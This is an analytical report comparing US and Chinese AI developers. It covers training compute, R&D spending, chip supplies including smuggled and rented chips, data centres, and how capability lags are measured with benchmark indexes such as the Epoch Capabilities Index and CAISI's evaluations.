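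The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4 to 23.5%), but this figure is too low because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns.

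All three shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending. The data support the general finding that most R&D spending goes to work other than final runs, but with only three companies and margins this wide, they are too weak to show that Chinese companies consistently devote a larger share to final runs.

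### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments

Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run, but compute estimates often omit it because developers rarely disclose how much compute it took. Epoch guessed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning for a model based on GPT-4o could therefore have taken anywhere from 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher figure equals the estimate for all of Qwen3-Max's training.

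Counting operations also understates how much hardware reinforcement learning needs. The model must generate long answers before it can learn from them, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so the same number of operations takes more chip-hours. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5 to 20% for this stage, although their appendix gives 1 to 10%.

Some training text is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. The estimate of a new model's training compute includes the operations used to learn from this text but not those used to write it. The databases also leave out experiments and abandoned runs, because these don't produce a released model.

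These omissions matter more after 2024, when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Leaving out reinforcement learning also makes the backward-looking lag of recent Chinese models too long. For most of them, the lag is measured from GPT-4, which came out before reasoning models, so the operations left out are mainly those of the Chinese models. The forward-looking lag could be too long or too short, because the latest US models use reinforcement learning too.

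### Company budgets

Total compute budgets show a large gap, but they include the cost of serving users. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are not representative of Alibaba or ByteDance, whose AI teams can draw on much larger parent businesses.

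US budgets have since grown. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

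Epoch also estimates how many chips the US developers use. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. At the end of 2025, it put OpenAI at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million. The intervals are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

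The data don't cover any Chinese developer, but the $141 million that MiniMax spent would rent between 5,000 and 11,000 H100s for a year at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. OpenAI already had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, though it needed some of them to serve users.

Chinese developers' accounts also point to a chip shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. The remarks leaked in July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. The 200,000 figure is Liang's estimate of what DeepSeek needs, given while explaining a constraint to investors, rather than a measurement of what rivals use.

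### Data centres and national totals

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, since August 2026. Analysts used satellite images to see when the buildings began operating, and combined them with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on chip supply and efficiency.

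Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, which has about 946 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so each megawatt at Horinger supports about 40% as much computing as a megawatt at Colossus 2.

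Horinger reached 80,000 H100-equivalents two years after the first data centre to do so, a Google site that Epoch AI dates to August 2024. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then. At that pace, a site with 7% of the largest one's capacity is 27 months behind, close to the two-year gap between the dates.

Horinger may not be the right Chinese site for this comparison. Transformer also reported in July 2026 that Zhipu had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only domestic chips. If that data centre were full and as efficient as Horinger, it would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of an April 2026 estimate of all Chinese-made computing capacity, so the one-gigawatt figure more likely refers to planned capacity than to chips already running.

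The gap between China and the US is smaller in total national computing capacity. The US has received 72% of the computing capacity in AI chips sold worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, including domestically made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US share is about seven times China's, compared with 14 times for the two data centres and 26 times for the final training runs of Grok 4 and Kimi K3, using the middle estimate for Kimi K3.

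One reason for the difference is that no single developer can use all the chips in a national total, so the total is a poor guide to any one company's resources. Blablová and Rahman (2025) noted in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that dozens of Chinese developers share the domestic supply and that much of it goes to inference. The US stock also has many other uses. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

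### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also use chips that a count of domestic production or legal imports would miss. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to add up every source in April 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
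| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese-made chips are only a third of the total, or about half with legal imports included. The 1.8 million chips inside China barely exceed the number OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

A second ChinaTalk analysis instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, but the second warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

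Evidence for smuggling comes mostly from indictments and investigative reporting. Allegations up to the end of 2025 total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about a quarter of what China had made or legally imported. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

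Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch estimates that smuggling, including undetected cases, totals 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

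Renting chips is usually legal, and some contracts are public. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the contract covers the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s, nearly half of Horinger's computing power.

The total computing power that China rents from the cloud is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported rentals. The upper figure is roughly all the computing power available for rent worldwide, minus what US frontier developers use. King thinks the total is probably near the lower figure.

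Documented cases suggest that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could do this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but distance matters much less once the data is on site. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025).

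Moonshot may have done something similar with Kimi K3. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If so, an estimate based on China's legal chip stock would miss the chips used to train its largest open-weight model. The operation-count estimates for Kimi K3 would not change, because they depend on the model and its training data rather than on who owned the chips.

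### The best measure to compare with capability

The best measure for comparing a developer's resources with its models' capability would be all the compute it used for R&D in the year or two before release, including compute from rented and smuggled chips. This would count the experiments and synthetic data generation that shaped the model. It would exclude compute used to serve users, which is part of a company's total budget, and other companies' chips, which are part of a national total. It should be measured in operations or chip-hours rather than dollars, because companies pay different prices for compute.

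Such a measure would still require judging how far back to count, because one experiment can benefit several later models. Final-run compute is better for the narrower question of how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training. It is also the only measure available for enough individual models to establish when each country reached a given level.

R&D compute figures are scarce because few companies have a reason to publish them. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time, and Google and Meta use their chips for both AI research and other businesses. ChinaTalk asked the four major US cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending only because they were going public. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was reportedly preparing its own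 Hong Kong listing in July 2026, which could produce a comparable figure.

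## Capability lag measured with a combined index

The lag in training compute can be measured from a list of compute estimates and release dates, but capability has no common unit. Benchmark scores are the nearest substitute, though no single benchmark can distinguish the best models of 2023 from each other and also do so for the best models of 2026. Epoch AI and a US government evaluator therefore both combine many benchmarks into one scale. Their main results are that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and by about eight months in spring 2026.

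### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then answer almost every question correctly, and their scores bunch together. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, while DeepSeek-R1, which was almost ten months older, scored 87.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix faults in real software, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.4%. A lag estimated from MMLU-Pro scores would therefore depend on differences of one or two percentage points.

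A harder benchmark has the opposite problem, because early models all score close to zero on it. Tracking the lag over several years therefore requires several benchmarks, but few models have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. With so many scores missing, a simple average would favour models tested mostly on easy benchmarks.

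### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Examiners face a similar problem when students take different exams. Item response theory (IRT) solves it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A student who does well on questions that most others get wrong gets a high ability estimate, and a question that only strong students answer correctly gets a high difficulty estimate.

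Ho and colleagues applied this idea to whole benchmarks, and their method is the basis of the ECI. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. It is higher when the benchmark's tasks are closer to one another in difficulty.

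The calculation is easiest to follow with two models and two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so suppose that the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Solving the formula for capability gives

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

where *s* is the score. On the easy benchmark, 73% corresponds to a capability of 1 and 88% to a capability of 2. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must equal B's capability, 2. Model A is one unit below this and scores 12%, which requires a slope of 2.

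Suppose a Chinese developer releases Model C and tests it only on the hard benchmark, where it scores 27%. The formula gives it a capability of 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. This puts Model C above A but below B, even though it was never tested on the easy benchmark. If A and B are successive US record holders and B came out six months before C, the lag is six months.

Real data has many more scores than unknowns, and no set of values fits them all exactly. Ho and colleagues chose the values with the smallest squared errors, adding a small penalty for extreme ones. They included only models with at least four benchmark scores. Epoch AI keeps that minimum and now uses 41 benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A different scale would change the scores but not the lags, because the order of the models and their relative distances would stay the same.

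Unlike ordinary IRT, the index uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, which many developers and evaluators do not publish. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The result therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks cover each skill.

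Developers report some of the scores themselves and may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by including results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome.

### Counting the lag day by day

Epoch AI calculates the lag between the countries as follows:

1. For each country, list the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out.
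2. Drop the first model on each list. These are Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, which probably were not the best models of their time. They come first only because the data start in January 2023.
3. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model so far and count the time since the best US model was last at or below that score. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

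Epoch found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. US developers made every model at the frontier during this period. The 14-month lag began with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and ended in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2, the first Chinese model to match it by Epoch's scores at the time.

Because the rule counts every day, the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. The mean is therefore longer than the typical lag on the day a leading Chinese model comes out. The table applies the rule to the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

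| Day | Best Chinese model | ECI | First US model more than a point above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 15 months |
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | 1 week |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1 month |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 3 months |
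| 31 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3-pro (10 June 2025) | 7 months |

The first row shows how refitting the scores can change the longest wait. In the scores from December 2025, DeepSeek-V2 was within a point of GPT-4. In the later scores it is 1.6 points below, so the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 becomes Alibaba's Qwen2-72B of June 2024, and the longest wait grows from 14 months to 15. But refitting shortens the lag at the end of 2025. Epoch originally found that no Chinese model had caught up with o3, which put the lag on 31 December at 8.5 months. By the later scores, two had come within a point of o3, and the lag was under seven months.

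The lag in the second row depends on the one-point tolerance. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close enough to count as equal, so the lag starts with the release of o1-mini, a week before Qwen2.5-72B. Without the tolerance, the lag would start with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and be three months.

Three of the lags in the table are shorter than Epoch's published minimum of four months. Changes in the scores do not fully explain this, since the December 2025 scores also give a lag of about five weeks for DeepSeek-R1. That lag would be just over four months if measured from OpenAI's release of o1-mini, the best US model that DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken, instead of o1, the first US model that stayed ahead of it. Epoch may have counted the lags in a way it did not fully describe.

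The seven-month mean is less sensitive to these choices than the individual lags. With the September 2026 scores, the rule as written gives a mean lag of about six months for the period from September 2023 to the end of 2025. Much of that average comes from the time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4. From June 2024 onwards, the mean is about four months.

Missing data may also make that early wait look longer than it was. The September 2026 scores omit Zhipu's GLM-4 (January 2024) and ByteDance's Doubao-pro (May 2024), two of the largest Chinese models of their time by training compute. If GLM-4 was as capable as GPT-4, the wait was ten months rather than 14 or 15.

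### Open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models found a lag of four months for early 2026. It covers a more recent period than Epoch's comparison of the two countries and treats uncertainty differently. Epoch bootstrapped the benchmark scores, refitted the index to each random sample, and compared the open model with each earlier record holder within the same sample. This matters because the two models' errors are related, so an unusual set of benchmarks may shift both scores while the difference between them stays about the same.

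An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models because they count as having caught up whenever the difference is not statistically significant. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was six months instead of four. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

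The result applies fairly well to China because Chinese companies made the best open models throughout these months. Chinese closed models made little difference for most of the period. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through Alibaba's service, scored about a point higher than the best open model when it came out at the end of March, but Zhipu's GLM-5.1 passed it a week later.

The two comparisons differ more for earlier years. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by three months on average since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. The seven-month lag between the countries covers nearly the same period. One reason for the difference is that Meta, a US company, also published leading open models, which shortened the open-model lag but not the Chinese one. In the summer of 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0, while the best Chinese model scored 125.3.

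Epoch also gives two reasons the four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than their public results suggest, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Both would also make China's lag behind the US look shorter than it is.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) applied IRT to individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. It used the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

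*p*_ij = σ(*θ*_i − *δ*_j)

Here *p* is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, *θ* is the model's capability, and *δ* is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope parameter, so the method assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Adding a fourth mathematics benchmark to the three in its results table would therefore not increase the influence of mathematics, but it probably would in the ECI. CAISI also gave the models the same budgets and the same software for working on tasks, whereas the ECI combines results from different test set-ups.

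CAISI reports capability as an "Elo" score, named after the rating system used in chess. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

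CAISI fitted trend lines to the best US and Chinese models and found that the US led by roughly eight months. It described DeepSeek-V4-Pro as performing similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only about two months.

The 95% margins on the two Elo scores are 28 points each. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the US frontier rose 460 points in about eight and a half months, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. Margins this small probably do not account for the chance that a different set of benchmarks would have ranked the models differently.

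The ECI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in almost the same place. Its score in September 2026 was 149.2, less than a point below GPT-5. Even so, the lag can be anything from about five to eight and a half months, depending on the rule:

| Starting point | Date | Lag on 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First US model with a higher score (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| First US model more than a point higher (GPT-5 Pro) | 7 October 2025 | 6.5 months |
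| The same rule for Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model on the ECI (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 5 months |

The second figure could easily change, because GPT-5 Pro exceeds the one-point limit by only 0.05. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored slightly higher, its lag would be counted from Gemini 3 Pro and would also be about five months.

CAISI called DeepSeek-V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores almost 2 points higher on the ECI, although the two models' intervals overlap. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore compatible with the five or six months from Epoch's method. The two evaluators largely agree on how capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro was, and much of the difference between their estimates comes from which Chinese model they use and when they start counting.

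### How many months a few points are worth

At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, one point is worth about 26 days. A 90% interval of a few points therefore covers several months:

| Model | ECI, September 2026 | 90% interval | Width in points | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 | 3.8 | 3 |
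| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 | 3.2 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 146.8 | 140.2–147.9 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 17.3 | 15 |

For a well-tested model, uncertainty in its own score means the lag could be one or two months longer or shorter than the central estimate. A lag of five months is therefore hard to distinguish from one of six, but not from one of twelve.

The same uncertainty in score corresponded to more time when the frontier was advancing more slowly. In an analysis of data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, with 90% intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, has an interval 7.2 points wide, which is almost 11 months of progress at 8 points a year. GPT-4's interval is wider still, from 120.8 to 130.1. The scores alone therefore cannot establish exactly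 when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

The lag is also uncertain because the frontier's pace is uncertain. If the frontier rises by 13 to 18 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of five to seven months. The frontier rises unevenly, too: the US record rose by only 0.3 points from August to mid-November 2025, and then Gemini 3 Pro raised it by almost 3. An error of half a point in a model's score can therefore leave the lag unchanged or change it by more than three months, depending on where the score falls.

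Like the intervals for the compute trends, the ECI intervals do not account for errors common to all the samples. If Chinese developers trained more heavily for public benchmarks than US developers did, their models' scores would be too high in nearly every sample.

### Whether capability can be a single number

Both methods give each model one capability value and assume that it applies to every kind of task. If this were exactly true, a model that was better on one benchmark would be better on all of them, apart from chance. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 do not fit this pattern:

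| Benchmark | Skill | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1% | 82.2% |
| GPQA | Science | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 40.0% | 46.9% |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking five and a half months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The mathematics and science results suggest that Moonshot needed less time than that to overtake Claude Opus 4, but the software and cybersecurity results suggest that it needed more, so no single lag is right for both groups of skills.

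Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions among US models. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. They also cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that two underlying factors explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

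Still, a single number predicts a large part of the results. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also tested the index against a measure they had not used to build it, the "time horizon" published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

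A single number is therefore a reasonable summary of how models rank overall, and both methods support a Chinese lag of several months. But the lag is an average over skills, so its length depends on how much weight each skill receives. If a model is two months behind in mathematics and ten months behind in cybersecurity, an index with many mathematics benchmarks will give a shorter lag than one that weights the two equally. Epoch now publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so the lag in each can be measured directly.

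## How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best US models at building web pages. But on very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than a seven-month-old US model. Its capability lag can range from zero to more than seven months, depending on the test.

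### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100. Kimi K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table sets the scores on this index, as listed in The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, beside those that Epoch AI published for the ECI in September 2026:

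| Model | Release | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 56 | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 60 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 59 | 161.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 57 | 157.3 |

scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. These are the times since the releases of Fable 5, the first US model to score higher than Kimi K3, and Opus 4.8, which scored just below Kimi K3. The same method gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the preliminary ECI.

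Using Epoch's official score does not change the second range. That score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be about seven months at the bottom of the interval and just under three months at the top, which is still longer than the lag on the other index.

scaling01 gives two reasons for the difference. Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand, and 58% of the total goes to agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, and to short coding problems. Kimi K3 is strong at both. The index also ignores difficulty, so a point gained on an easy test can count as much as one gained on a hard test. The ECI takes difficulty into account.

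These choices seem to affect the ranking of older US models more than Kimi K3's own position. On both indexes, Kimi K3 is almost level with Opus 4.8, which is seven weeks older. The indexes differ more on the models OpenAI released in the spring. GPT-5.5, from April, ranks no higher than Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index but is 1.3 points ahead of it on the ECI. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, also has a higher ECI than Kimi K3.

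A conversion that scaling01 worked out before Epoch had tested Kimi K3 points the same way. It predicts a model's ECI from its share *s* of the 100 points on the Artificial Analysis index:

ECI = *a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to models that have both scores. The formula predicted 158.3 for Kimi K3, a point above the official score. The frontier has recently been gaining a point in less than a month, so Kimi K3's own scores explain only a small part of the three-month difference.

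Trend lines fitted to each country's best models give longer lags on both indexes, 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's and 6.1 months on the ECI. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability, which seems fair, since the score depends mostly on office and coding work.

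### Benchmarks the developer chose

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the benchmarks tested agent tasks, twelve vision, eight coding, and three knowledge and reasoning. None covered cybersecurity or very long documents, and mathematics appeared only in one visual test and in questions within two of the knowledge tests.

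Moonshot acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model's overall performance trails both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting benchmark wins would instead put Kimi K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two other Chinese models show how much the lag can change when someone else chooses the tests:

| Model | Source of the comparison | Similar US models | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
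| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own statement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3–6 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, for coding | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Up to 2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The first row is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek itself was more cautious, writing in its technical report that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The three US models that DeepSeek named as comparable were four to five months old.

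On the ECI, that comparison holds for only one of the three models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.2, less than a point below Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are both about 4 points ahead. DeepSeek's statement therefore somewhat overstates the model's capability, though it is much closer to the independent estimates than DeepSeek's benchmark table is.

The figures for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI tested it in several subjects, so the two did not measure quite the same thing. But CAISI also disputed the coding result. On a software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6, an older model than either of those Z.ai named.

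### Different lags in different skills

Kimi K3's best result came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It scored 1,679 in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Fable 5 scored 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead this ranking, so by this measure Chinese models did not trail US models.

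That result was Kimi K3's best, but it does not count towards the model's ECI. Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that rate models by pairwise votes.

FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, gives almost the opposite result. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. scaling01 noted that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. OpenAI had released that model in December 2025, so the lag in this kind of mathematics is more than seven months.

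Kimi K3 was also well behind in cybersecurity. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The leading US models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

The 44-point difference does not show how many months Kimi K3 trails US models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview (launched in April), 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. All three are above Kimi K3's score, which suggests a lag of at least three months. The lag could be much longer, because CAISI listed no older US model. The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in the first and 24% in the second.

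Chinese models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 in this field, which put it just over four months behind, compared with six months overall. UK AISI found a similar lag in its own tests, which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that require many steps in a row.

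A statement such as "China is four months behind in cybersecurity" may therefore be true of one Chinese model but not of a stronger one released a month later. Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but the US models it is compared with have also improved.

### Why a percentage is not a number of months

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index had already given 2.7% in the spring.

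Such percentages depend on where a scale starts. Kimi K3's ECI is 5.2 points below Fable 5's, a gap of 3.2%. If Epoch had set its scale so that every score was 100 points lower, the same gap would be 8.2%, with no change in the lag.

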